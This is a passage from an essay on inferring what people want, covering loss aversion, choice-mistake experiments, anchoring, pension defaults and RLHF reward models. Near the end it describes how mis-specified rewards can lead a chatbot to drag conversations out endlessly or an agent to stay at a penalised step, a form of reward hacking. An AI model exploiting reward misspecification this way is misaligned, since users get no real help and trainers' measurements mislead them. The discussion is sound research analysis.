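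A better argument against him starts with the friend offering a hundred of these tosses. The man would refuse each one if he considered it alone. If he looked only at the total, he would expect to gain £500, with a 31 per cent chance of losing money. Even with losses weighted 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the total scores about +230, so he would accept. His answer therefore depends on whether he considers the tosses separately or together, although the money is the same.

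This shows that his choices conflict, but not which of them he should give up. Perhaps he has never thought about the total and would be glad to have it pointed out. Or perhaps each losing toss would spoil his evening, in which case the odds for the package leave out something he cares about. The assistant could show him those odds and see whether he starts accepting single tosses. As with Norma's predictions about pizza, it could also check whether he consistently expects a £100 loss to feel worse than it does, which would be a factual error.

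Small probabilities raise the same problem. With the 1992 weights, a man would pay up to £2.76 for a 1 per cent chance of £50, which is worth 50p on average. He may know that the chance is 1 per cent, so he need not have a false belief, unlike the man who overestimated the danger of ice. If he is paying for a week of pleasant hope, we would expect him to pay less when the draw is held immediately. If he pays just as much, hope is a poor explanation, but he hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

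### Correcting what patients say

Doctors and health economists face the same choice as the assistant when they measure how much people value different states of health. One common method is to ask people what chance of success would make a risky treatment as attractive as staying as they are. Another is to describe a gamble and ask which certain outcome would be equally good. If people followed expected utility theory, the two methods would give the same utilities, but the utilities differ systematically.

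In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose using prospect theory to interpret people's answers and expected utility to recommend a decision. Suppose a woman with a bad knee is considering an operation that would either cure it (utility 1) or leave it much worse (utility 0). She says she would be indifferent between having the operation and leaving the knee alone if the chance of success were 90 per cent. The usual calculation gives her present knee a utility of 0.9.

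If she is loss averse and takes her present knee as the reference point, success is a gain of $1-u$ and failure a loss of $u$. Leaving probability weighting aside, her indifference means that

$$0.9\,(1-u) = 2.25 \times 0.1 \times u,$$

so $u$ is 0.8. Adding Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights lowers it to about 0.65.

Suppose her surgeon succeeds 85 per cent of the time. The uncorrected utility of 0.9 counts against the operation, but the corrected utility of 0.8 counts in favour of it, even though she has said that 85 per cent is not enough for her. The estimate that she weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains describes how she chooses, and evidence could show it to be wrong. Leaving that weight out of the recommendation also requires the view that her fear of getting worse should not count for more than her hope of getting better.

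Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the descriptive step without needing to know what anyone really wanted. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods, which is good evidence that loss aversion and probability weighting had caused it. The result isn't evidence that the woman would be better off with the operation, because someone who thinks her fear deserves its full weight would also expect the correction to make the two methods agree.

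The correction also uses typical sizes for the biases, so it would wrongly lower the utility of a patient who weighs gains and losses equally. Bleichrodt and colleagues call these sizes speculative, and recommend the correction for cases where the biases can't be discussed with the person. *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004) examines corrections to two standard measures of how people value health. Health services use such measures to compare treatments, so a correction could change which treatments they pay for, including for patients nobody has interviewed.

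### Asking people which choices were mistakes

Where an interview is possible, the analyst could let people decide for themselves which of their choices were mistakes. Researchers first tried this with a problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, having chosen first between A and B, and then, in a separate problem, between C and D:

| Ticket | A | B | C | D |
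|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 million | Nothing | £1 million | Nothing |
| 2 to 11 | £1 million | £5 million | £1 million | £5 million |
| 12 to 100 | £1 million | £1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. No utility function allows this combination, because in each problem tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, and on the other eleven tickets A is identical to C and B to D. The rule that shared outcomes should not affect a choice is called the sure-thing principle. Leonard Savage, who built his own version of expected utility theory on it, at first chose as Allais expected, but then changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, whereas someone who chooses D and draws it would probably have expected to win nothing anyway.

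In Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment with this problem, participants who had broken the principle read a defence of it, and those who had followed it read a defence of breaking it. When they chose again, breaking it was still the most common pattern. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note that the experiment had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, but that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed the result by modern standards.

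Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about the rules in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They showed 110 participants, mostly students, six basic rules of rational choice. One was transitivity, the rule that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it determine a choice or to choose for themselves. They then chose between lotteries for real money. When their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the conflict on screen and could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing.

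Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the reverse of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the example above, to test whether people accept any rule a researcher offers. On average, about 85 per cent of participants accepted each sensible rule and about 10 per cent accepted each reversed one. Accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. The table shows what participants did when their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted.

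| | Number of conflicts | Changed their choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The remaining participants responded in other ways, such as changing their choices but still breaking the rule. Nobody changed their choices to fit the reversed version of transitivity, which is good evidence that violations of transitivity were errors.

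The evidence is much weaker for independence, the rule most relevant to prospect theory. It requires someone who prefers one lottery to another to keep that preference when the same chance of some third lottery is mixed into both. Choosing A and D breaks this rule. In an online version with 500 participants, people resolved 31 per cent of conflicts with independence by changing their choices to fit it. They did the same in 31 per cent of conflicts with the reversed rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to inattention, and people who understood the task less well were more likely to accept the reversed rule. But if people revise just as readily to fit a rule that makes no sense, their revisions don't show that their original choices were mistakes.

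Unresolved conflicts are also hard to interpret. Dominance requires people to take the lottery that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money. Although 90 per cent of participants accepted this rule, they left almost half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Few people want less money, so the participants had probably become tired or had not understood the explanation. The experiment also involved no losses (every prize was between $0 and $30), so it provides no direct evidence about whether people regard loss aversion as a mistake.

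In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tried to make the rules easier to grasp. They gave 596 Cornell University students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting the same choice in several ways. For example, a student might see a gamble as two stages, each with an even chance, and later as a single stage with the probabilities multiplied. When the answers differed, the program showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing each time. It also asked about pairs of answers that agreed.

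The 237 students who came back for a second session some weeks later changed 46 per cent of their inconsistent choices when questioned, but only 1.9 per cent of their consistent ones. The share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent by the end. So the students didn't change their answers merely because someone asked about them. But they may have guessed that a researcher who points out a difference between their answers wants it removed, which Benjamin and colleagues regard as the main limitation of all such methods.

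One kind of inconsistency did not become less common when students reconsidered their choices. They sometimes chose differently when the screen also showed, in grey, what could have happened earlier but had not. Under expected utility theory, this should make no difference. Benjamin and colleagues connect the exception to reference points, because people may judge an outcome against what they might have had. Of everything they tested, this is the closest to loss aversion. They also found no systematic change in how cautious the students were, so the experiment does not support an assistant overriding people's caution on the ground that they would abandon it on reflection.

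Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design because they suspected that absurd rules make ordinary ones look more attractive. They left out the reversed rules, let people revisit all their choices, and picked lotteries that someone might have a reason to choose against the rules. In one of them, the options pay as follows:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
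| Second option | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first option is better by the dominance rule, because both options offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent. But someone who chooses the first option may receive nothing when the second would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, Loomes and colleagues found that 42 per cent of people chose the second option.

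Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later accepted the rule and changed their choices to follow it, and as intentional if the person kept violating the rule and did not accept it. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. This probably overstates how many people had thought the matter through, since someone who never understood the rule would also not accept it and would keep their choices. The dominance rule was the exception to this pattern, unsurprisingly, since it is the hardest rule to object to.

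The results of these experiments differ so much partly because each experiment gives people different reasons to reconsider. Showing people a rule encourages them to follow it, while showing them the €30 they might miss encourages them to break it. A revision that corrects an error should survive a good opposing argument and carry over, weeks later, to new gambles that nobody has explained. A revision that disappears once the researcher leaves looks more like the result of persuasion. Even a lasting change could be a new preference rather than a corrected error, as with the man who learned to love opera, so it helps to ask people what they had misunderstood. An answer like "I thought the chances were different" describes an error, but "I suppose one ought to be consistent" may not.

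### Whether expected utility is a neutral standard

The strongest reason to treat violations as mistakes, whatever people think of them, is that they can cost people money for nothing in return. Suppose the man accepts the package of a hundred tosses, and the friend then offers to cancel any toss for £1. The man considers each toss alone and pays to cancel it. He ends up £100 poorer with no tosses left, when he could have declined the package for nothing. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump. He would surely consider this a bad result. But he could avoid it either by accepting single tosses or by refusing the package, and he could refuse the package without becoming any less cautious.

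John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's choices maximise expected utility if they satisfy four rules: transitivity, independence, continuity and completeness. Continuity requires preferences to vary smoothly with probability. Completeness requires the person to be able to rank any two options, even if only as equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the most extensive defence of these rules, by Johan Gustafsson, uses a money pump to establish completeness and then relies on completeness to argue for the other three.

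Some philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, which means preferring one of any two options or being indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can't rank a career in music against one in law, and still can't when the music job pays slightly more. She gives up the better-paid music job for the law job, then gives up the law job for the worse-paid music job, and is now worse off than when she began. Elliott Thornley replies to Gustafsson that she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under that policy she would refuse the last exchange, so she could keep her incomplete preferences without being exploited.

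The man who refuses the coin toss can rank his options, so this reply does not directly defend loss aversion. It does weaken the case for the rules he might break, insofar as that case depends on completeness. A defender of expected utility could defend those rules separately, and transitivity has considerable support from the people who changed their choices to satisfy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite work by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets protect people who do not maximise expected utility, which makes endless exploitation less of a worry. Still, when Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss how to model human choices, they list loss aversion among people's "deviations from optimality" without supplying the standard for judging losses that this phrase requires.

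Incomplete preferences are a problem for preference inference even if nobody considers them irrational. Suppose a woman has not formed a preference between music and law. A program that represents her wants with a single reward function has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal. If she has taken a few more music lessons than law courses, the program will rank music slightly higher, and an assistant that maximises the inferred reward may steer her towards music before she has made up her mind. The program could instead test whether she regards the two as equal by adding a small bonus to one. If she does, she should now prefer the option with the bonus. If she remains just as undecided, there is no ranking for the program to infer.

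## Anchors and defaults change what people choose

The woman who can't rank music against law at least knows she is undecided. But people will also name a definite price for something when they would have named a very different one if they had just been thinking about another number.

*Coherent Arbitrariness*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, describes an experiment in which 55 business students looked at six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their US social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to answer carefully. The table compares the average bids of the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest.

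| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the number that causes it an anchor. The bids still followed a pattern, as more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

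Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and her number ends in 25. Her range for the average wine includes $25, so she could say yes or no to buying it at that price. If she says yes, for whatever reason, she will then value that bottle at $25 or more and the rare one at more still. Her later answers would look orderly to someone who saw only those, even though her first answer could easily have been no.

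The students may not have known how much they would enjoy a keyboard or a book. In a second experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds, so they knew what they were pricing. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. When they next stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for various lengths of time, the first group wanted 40 cents on average and the second wanted 60. Other economists have since found much weaker anchoring with ordinary goods, so the threefold differences in the table may be unusually large. But even a small effect leaves an analyst with two prices for the same thing and no obvious way to choose between them.

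### Three ways to lower the price of chocolates

Armstrong compares anchoring with two other ways of changing what people pay for chocolates. In one, the seller is rude instead of polite. In the other, the chocolates taste disgusting instead of delicious. He has not run these experiments, but he is surely right that people would pay less in both. The data would look much the same in all three cases, since one detail changes and the price falls. Yet almost everyone would call the effect of the anchor a bias and the effect of the taste a preference, and people would disagree about the rude seller.

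Evidence about the cause could settle part of that disagreement. If a buyer would pay a rude man less because he thinks the chocolates will taste worse, a blind tasting can show whether he is wrong. If he would pay full price for the same box from a vending machine, and says he does not want to give his money to someone unpleasant, then he cares about the seller's manners. Someone who thinks sensible shoppers ignore manners might still call the lower price a bias, and a tasting would not change that view.

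People widely agree about the digits, which suggests that we can reject them as a reason without holding any particular view of the good life. But we cannot tell from this agreement whether the keyboard is worth $16 or $56 to a student.

### A circle of mistakes and preferences

Bernheim points out that economists often define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with the person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. An analyst who thinks the keyboard is really worth $16 can dismiss the bid of $56 as a mistake and cite the remaining bids as evidence for $16. Another analyst can do the reverse, and nothing in the bids would prove either of them wrong.

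Bernheim's own definition requires evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This requirement avoids this circularity when Norma misremembers what is in a box. It helps less with the keyboard, because a student who bids $56 knows what a keyboard does and knows that the digits come from her social security number and have nothing to do with computers.

Bernheim suspects that in such cases there is no true value to find. Psychologists speak of constructed preferences, which people put together at the moment of choice. He describes being troubled by a financial setback, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, all at once and with no overall feeling of well-being. He combines these feelings only when he has to choose or answer a question, and the weight he gives each may depend on what stands out at the time. If he is right, the analyst is looking for an $R$, in the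 notation of the first section, that did not exist before the choice and may differ at the next one.

Asking people how happy something makes them would not uncover a hidden total either. Bernheim imagines a party guest, Norma, who says wine would make her happier but chooses a soft drink because she has to drive home. Her answer depends on what she takes "happy" to mean, and it leaves out the drive home, which also matters to her. Bernheim gives her choice more authority because she was trying to pick what was best for her overall, which is also the aim of anyone who has to choose on her behalf.

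The anchoring experiments fit this view, but they are also consistent with people having fixed values that the anchor distorts. The stable ranking of the keyboard and the trackball suggests that people have at least some preferences beforehand, even if they don't have prices in mind.

### The objection to purified preferences

Many economists assume that people have underlying preferences to uncover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, examine the practice of treating inconsistent decisions as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. They call this "preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. One of their examples is Bleichrodt and colleagues' method for correcting patients' answers for loss aversion.

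They object that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists have studied the shell in detail but do not explain how the agent inside reasons, or why its preferences should be more consistent than the ones we can observe.

Infante and colleagues develop the point using Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. They imagine a being called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact, but is otherwise just like an ordinary customer called Joe. The position of the cream cake might still affect SuperReasoner's choice, because knowing all about cake does not determine how much to want it, and seeing it close up could make anyone want it more. If so, Joe's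 preferences would still depend on how the food is displayed even if his errors of reasoning were removed.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When several companies supply identical electricity, a household that picks an expensive tariff has presumably failed to find the cheap one. We can rank the tariffs by price without relying on the household's judgement, but we have no such way to rank a coffee mug against money. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had been given a mug would typically sell it for no less than $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. We can call the difference irrational without knowing which figure to correct.

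Bernheim agrees that economists should not presuppose true preferences, but says his approach does not need them. It sets misunderstandings aside and leaves any remaining conflict unresolved. Infante and colleagues still see the method he developed with Antonio Rangel as similar to purification, because it discards choices made with impaired reasoning, and they find it "rather unhelpful" when it discards nothing. The philosopher Thoma (2021) argues that the method survives Sugden's criticism if economists rethink why they measure welfare this way. The objection seems to apply much more strongly to Bleichrodt and colleagues, who replace a patient's answer with a single corrected number, than to a method that can produce two numbers without choosing between them.

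### Ranking only what people choose consistently

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They call this the unambiguous choice relation and write it $P^*$. Let $C(X,f)$ be what the person would choose from a set of options $X$ in a frame $f$, and let $G$ contain all the combinations of options and frames that the analyst has decided to count. Then

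$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad y \notin C(X,f) \text{ for every } (X,f) \in G \text{ with } x \in X.$$

Suppose Norma always takes an apple if there is one, and never takes an orange if there is anything else. Between a pear and a banana, she chooses whichever someone mentions first. The relation ranks the apple above the other three fruits and the orange below them, but it does not rank the pear against the banana or imply that she is indifferent between them. An analyst can therefore say that she is better off with a banana than an orange without deciding which fruit should be mentioned first.

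The ranking cannot be circular. If $x$ ranked above $y$, $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$, then a person choosing among all three would have to pick one while a higher-ranked option was available, which the definition rules out.

Bernheim shows that this is the only ranking that meets three requirements. It must contain no cycles, it must place $x$ above $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, and it must never imply that a choice the analyst has decided to count was a mistake. Suppose a ranking places $x$ above $y$. Choosing $y$ when $x$ was available would then be a mistake, so by the third requirement the person never does so in any situation that counts, which is what $x\,P^*\,y$ means. Conversely, if $x\,P^*\,y$, the second requirement places $x$ above $y$. Once $G$ is chosen, the analyst has no further discretion over the ranking, because every decision about what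 is a mistake must be made in choosing $G$.

The relation can also put limits on how much something is worth. Suppose a woman would pay up to $3 for a mug in one frame, $4 in a second and $5 in a third:

| Price | First frame | Second frame | Third frame | What the relation ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | Buys | Buys | Buys | The mug |
| $3.50 | Keeps the money | Buys | Buys | Neither |
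| $4.50 | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Buys | Neither |
| $5.50 | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | The money |

The mug is therefore worth at least $3 and no more than $5 to her. Someone spending her money on her behalf should buy it for $2.50 and refuse it for $5.50, but the range doesn't settle whether to buy at $3.50. If the analyst learns that she thought the mug was cracked in the first frame, that frame can be dropped. The range then narrows to between $4 and $5, and the buyer should accept a price of $3.50. Dropping a frame can narrow the range or leave it unchanged, but can't widen it.

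The range for the keyboard would be much wider. If a student would have bid $16 after seeing a low number and $56 after seeing a high one, the method cannot determine whether she should buy a keyboard for $40. Her range for the trackball might be $9 to $26. Because the two ranges overlap, they do not show which product she prefers. But if she would take the keyboard over the trackball whatever number she had seen, the relation ranks the keyboard higher.

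### Default pension contributions

Researchers have tested the method most thoroughly on 401(k) plans, a type of American workplace pension. Employees pay in a share of their earnings, and many employers add a matching amount up to a limit. Employees who do nothing contribute at a default rate, which may be zero. They can choose another rate, but changing the default still strongly affects how much people save.

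Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov studied newly eligible employees at three companies that had changed their defaults, in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (2011; revised version published 2015). If people stay with a default only because opting out takes effort, avoiding that effort must be worth an implausible amount to them. For employees earning $40,000, the model's estimate of the average cost of opting out was above $3,200, excluding the 40 per cent for whom opting out seemed to cost nothing.

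Procrastination could explain this. The form may seem very burdensome when someone is about to fill it in, but trivial when they decide a day ahead. Bernheim and colleagues assumed that the day-ahead frame cuts the perceived cost to a hundredth, or about $25 to $30 for a typical employee. One might expect advice about the best default to depend heavily on which frame the analyst trusts.

The choice of frame made little difference. In both frames and at all three companies, the best default was a contribution of 6 per cent, the most the employers would match. The two valuations of any default mostly differed by less than half a per cent of earnings, or $200 a year for someone on $40,000. They were close because the cost of opting out matters only for people who opt out. An employee for whom the form seems to cost $3,000 will usually keep the default and never bear that cost. An employee for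 whom it seems to cost $50 may well opt out, but it makes little difference whether the analyst counts this as $50 or as 50 cents.

Judged by what employees thought in advance, the 6 per cent default was worth an average of 0.3 to 1.0 per cent of earnings more than a default of zero, depending on the company. Judged by what they thought in the moment, it was worth 0.6 to 2.3 per cent more. Since the 6 per cent default is better by either standard, an analyst can recommend it without deciding which judgement to trust. Bernheim regards this as evidence that the method can give useful advice even when people's choices conflict.

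However, Bernheim and colleagues find anchoring a more plausible explanation than procrastination. If a default of 3 per cent makes people feel that 3 per cent is about right, the average cost of opting out needs to be only $54 to explain their choices, and the model fits the data slightly better. But people then tend to judge whichever default is their anchor to be the best. They prove that if opting out costs nothing and choices made under every frame count, no default is unambiguously better than any other. The method therefore gives almost no advice if anchoring is the explanation, though it would give clear advice if procrastination were.

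An analyst could reach a recommendation by relying on a neutral frame, such as the choices people make when they must pick a contribution rate before starting the job and there is no default. By this standard, the default makes little difference to employees overall, and because higher contributions cost the employer and the government money, the best default is zero. Relying on this frame would be justified if employees wrongly take the default for useful information, since that is the kind of misunderstanding Bernheim requires. Researchers could test this by asking employees why they think the company chose the default rate. Without such evidence, the analyst would be ranking the frames after all. Even this frame may not be entirely neutral. Contributions at these companies also tended to bunch at multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests that people have anchors of their own.

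Goldin and Reck also study pension contributions, comparing a good default with pushing everyone to make an active choice. They find active choice is better if the real cost to employees of opting out is less than 6 to 9 per cent of the apparent cost, or about $120 to $180. Otherwise, the best policy is to minimise the number who opt out. The frame matters more here because an active choice imposes the effort on everyone, including people for whom it seems to cost thousands of dollars. Similarly, when Bernheim and colleagues simulated employees who decide in advance, nearly all opted out, and the gap between the two valuations grew to as much as 4 per cent of earnings.

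### People whom the default does not move

In separate work from 2020, Goldin and Reck infer preferences by assuming that people who make the same choice however it is framed reveal what they want. Suppose 30 per cent of employees join a pension plan when they have to opt in, and 80 per cent stay in it when they have to opt out. If nobody would go against the default in both cases, then 30 per cent join either way, 20 per cent stay out either way, and the other 50 per cent follow the default. Of the half who choose consistently, 60 per cent want the pension.

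The same percentage may not apply to the people who follow the default, since they may be younger or poorer, or care less about pensions. If Bernheim is right about constructed preferences, some of them may not have had a preference before they saw the form. Without a further assumption about this half, the share of all employees who want the pension could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent. An analyst could narrow the range by comparing people of similar age and income, which requires data but no view about whether people ought to save.

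The assumption about consistent choosers can also fail. Someone who does not understand how savings grow may stay out of the plan under either default, and will then look like someone who has considered a pension and does not want one.

### Deciding which choices to count

Bernheim describes a way to detect that kind of misunderstanding. Suppose a man can buy an investment that pays $24 in 15 days, or one that invests $10 at 6 per cent a day, compounded daily for 15 days. The two pay the same amount to within a few cents, but he would pay $18 for the first and $14 for the second. His choices alone put the value between $14 and $18. If he also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has good reason to discard the lower figure. Perhaps he added 60 cents a day and expected to receive $19. People who disagree about how much he should save or spend could still accept this correction, because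 it concerns arithmetic.

When people choose differently under two frames, that alone does not show that either choice was a mistake. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that people buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till, and they based their welfare analysis on the purchases made with the full price on the tag. Bernheim objects that shoppers in their own survey knew about the tax. Shoppers may not have thought of it in the aisle, which would be a misunderstanding. But perhaps a tag that mentions tax makes people think about paying the government, which they dislike more than paying a shop. The analyst would need evidence of what shoppers had in mind before discarding the purchases they made without such a tag.

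The number of frames also has no natural limit. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if an analyst counted every conceivable situation, people's choices might conflict so much that they would be almost useless as a guide. They would leave out situations that confuse or manipulate the person. But asking students whether they would pay $500 for a keyboard might raise the top of the range without confusing anyone, so the width of the range depends partly on which questions researchers have thought to ask.

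The analyst must also separate the frame from the options. If the chocolate seller's rudeness is part of the frame, the buyer has given two prices for the same thing, and his choices conflict. They don't conflict if the rudeness is part of what he pays for, because he has then priced two different things. Bernheim and Rangel suggest assigning to the frame whatever concerns the act of choosing, and to the option whatever concerns only the experience that follows, but the seller's rudeness doesn't fit neatly into either category.

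Even unambiguous choices can fail to reveal something a person cares about. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, imagines a man who always shares a prize equally with his partner because he would feel guilty about keeping it. He might be happier still if someone else gave him the whole prize, sparing him the guilt. His choices could not reveal this, because he would feel responsible for any arrangement he chose. The relation would unambiguously rank the equal split higher, and someone who relied on it to decide for him might choose wrongly. One could ask him how he would feel, though he may not want to admit the answer.

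As in the Danish study of car taxes, judging welfare also requires assuming that people are better off with what they choose. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) accepts this as a working presumption for regulators, provided that people are well informed and reasonably free from bias. But he argues that it can be wrong even about things people value for their own sake, because the ends they choose might make their lives go less well. An analyst who uses the relation only to describe what a person wants does not have to decide whether the person's choices are good for them, or which frame is better.

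A program that shops for the student still has to decide whether to buy the $40 keyboard. If it valued the keyboard at $36, the middle of her range, it wouldn't buy it, but nothing in her choices supports weighting both ends equally. It could ask her instead, but mentioning the price might change her answer.

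## People who compare the answers of language models

Companies that train language models also learn what people want by asking people. They often show a person, called a rater, two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A program uses many comparisons to build a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The company then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

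### From comparisons to scores

The usual reward model assumes noisy choice between two options, a special case known as the Bradley-Terry model. If answers $A$ and $B$ have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, a rater prefers $A$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))\big)},$$

where $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, an answer that scores 3 points more wins 95 per cent of the time. The program adjusts the scores until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible. Because a neural network computes the scores from the text, it can also score answers that no rater has seen.

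This method usually assumes a single noise level, meaning that raters are as reliable when they compare two proofs as when they compare two jokes. It also assumes that all raters have the same standards. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports poor agreement between individual raters, at 0.24 for written answers and 0.31 for spoken ones on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised these figures to 0.74 and 0.81.

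Raters can disagree sharply even when their average preference is measured reliably. Suppose three quarters of raters always want the shorter answer and the rest always want the longer one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the shorter answer an advantage of $\log 3$, or about 1.1 points. It would give the same advantage if every rater slightly preferred short answers and chose them three times out of four. Training the language model to be brief would suit everyone in the second case, but in the first case a quarter of raters would get answers they never choose.

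Each comparison covers a whole answer. A rater who prefers a rude but correct answer to a polite but wrong one gives only a single verdict, so the program has to infer from other comparisons how much each quality mattered. Training also commonly treats the whole reply as one action and ignores the rest of the conversation, though raters may well be thinking about what comes next.

### What a comparison expresses

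Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a holiday. It can give a generic itinerary, which ends the conversation, or ask what the person enjoys. A rater prefers the question 73 per cent of the time, so with a coefficient of 1, the question scores 1 point more than the itinerary. If the itinerary is worth 1 to the rater, the question scores 2. Researchers disagree about what such a score includes.

The most common account is that it contains only the reward so far, $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$, so being asked the question is worth 2 in itself. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose instead that people prefer whichever option has less regret, meaning that it falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. When outcomes are certain, the regret of a sequence that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ is

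$$V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T)\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward that anyone could still obtain from a state. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a third account, in which the score is the reward so far plus the future reward that the rater expects, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose the rater expects the question to lead to a tailored plan worth 3, but the chatbot can in fact only follow it with the same generic itinerary. The three accounts then give different values for the question:

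| Account | What the score of 2 includes | What being asked is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | Only the question | 2 |
| Regret, if the analyst assumes the rater knows what will follow | The question and a generic itinerary worth 1 | 1 |
| Reward so far plus expected future | The question and an expected plan worth 3 | −1 |

The rater finds the question a slight nuisance but puts up with it to get a better plan, and only the last account leads to that conclusion. Reaching it takes more information, because one comparison isn't enough to determine both how the rater values the question itself and what the rater expects.

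A chatbot that valued each question at 2 and added up its rewards over a conversation could score well by asking questions for ever and never planning the holiday. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that this kind of error can lead to the worst possible result. In the paper's example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant step, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward, and must then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the inferred reward gives the step even a little credit for leading to the goal. If the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough, the agent maximises the inferred reward by staying at the step for ever, where its true reward is −1 each time, the worst available. The paper also proves that when people compare single steps and take the future into account, the standard method learns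 a step's whole future value as if it were an immediate reward.

Training that treats every reply as the last avoids this problem. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that ignoring the future seems arbitrary if the scores are rewards. But if raters judge by regret, the scores already account for the future, and the chatbot should give the reply that scores highest. This gives the same code a better justification. However, an engineer who later treats the scores as rewards and adds them up over several turns may create a chatbot that drags conversations out or cuts them short.

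Which account describes people best is a factual question. In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van earns and loses money, then asked them to compare short stretches of driving. The researchers had told participants what everything in the game was worth, so it was possible to calculate what each account predicted. Over 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, the regret account assigned a typical probability of about 57 per cent to the choices people made, compared with 54 per cent for the account based on reward so far and 50 per cent for a coin toss. The regret account did better, but neither predicted the choices very well. The participants had also just learned to think about the van's eventual earnings, and people rating holiday plans may not think that far ahead.

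Marklund and Van Roy tested their account on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. Their program recovered the same reward from both, but even on a grid of 25 squares it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the average error to a tenth of the range of rewards. It learned faster when both paths in a comparison ended in the same place, because the expected future was then the same for each and cancelled out. In the holiday example, this would mean showing the rater two complete conversations that end in the same plan, one with the question and one without.

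### What raters think the model can do

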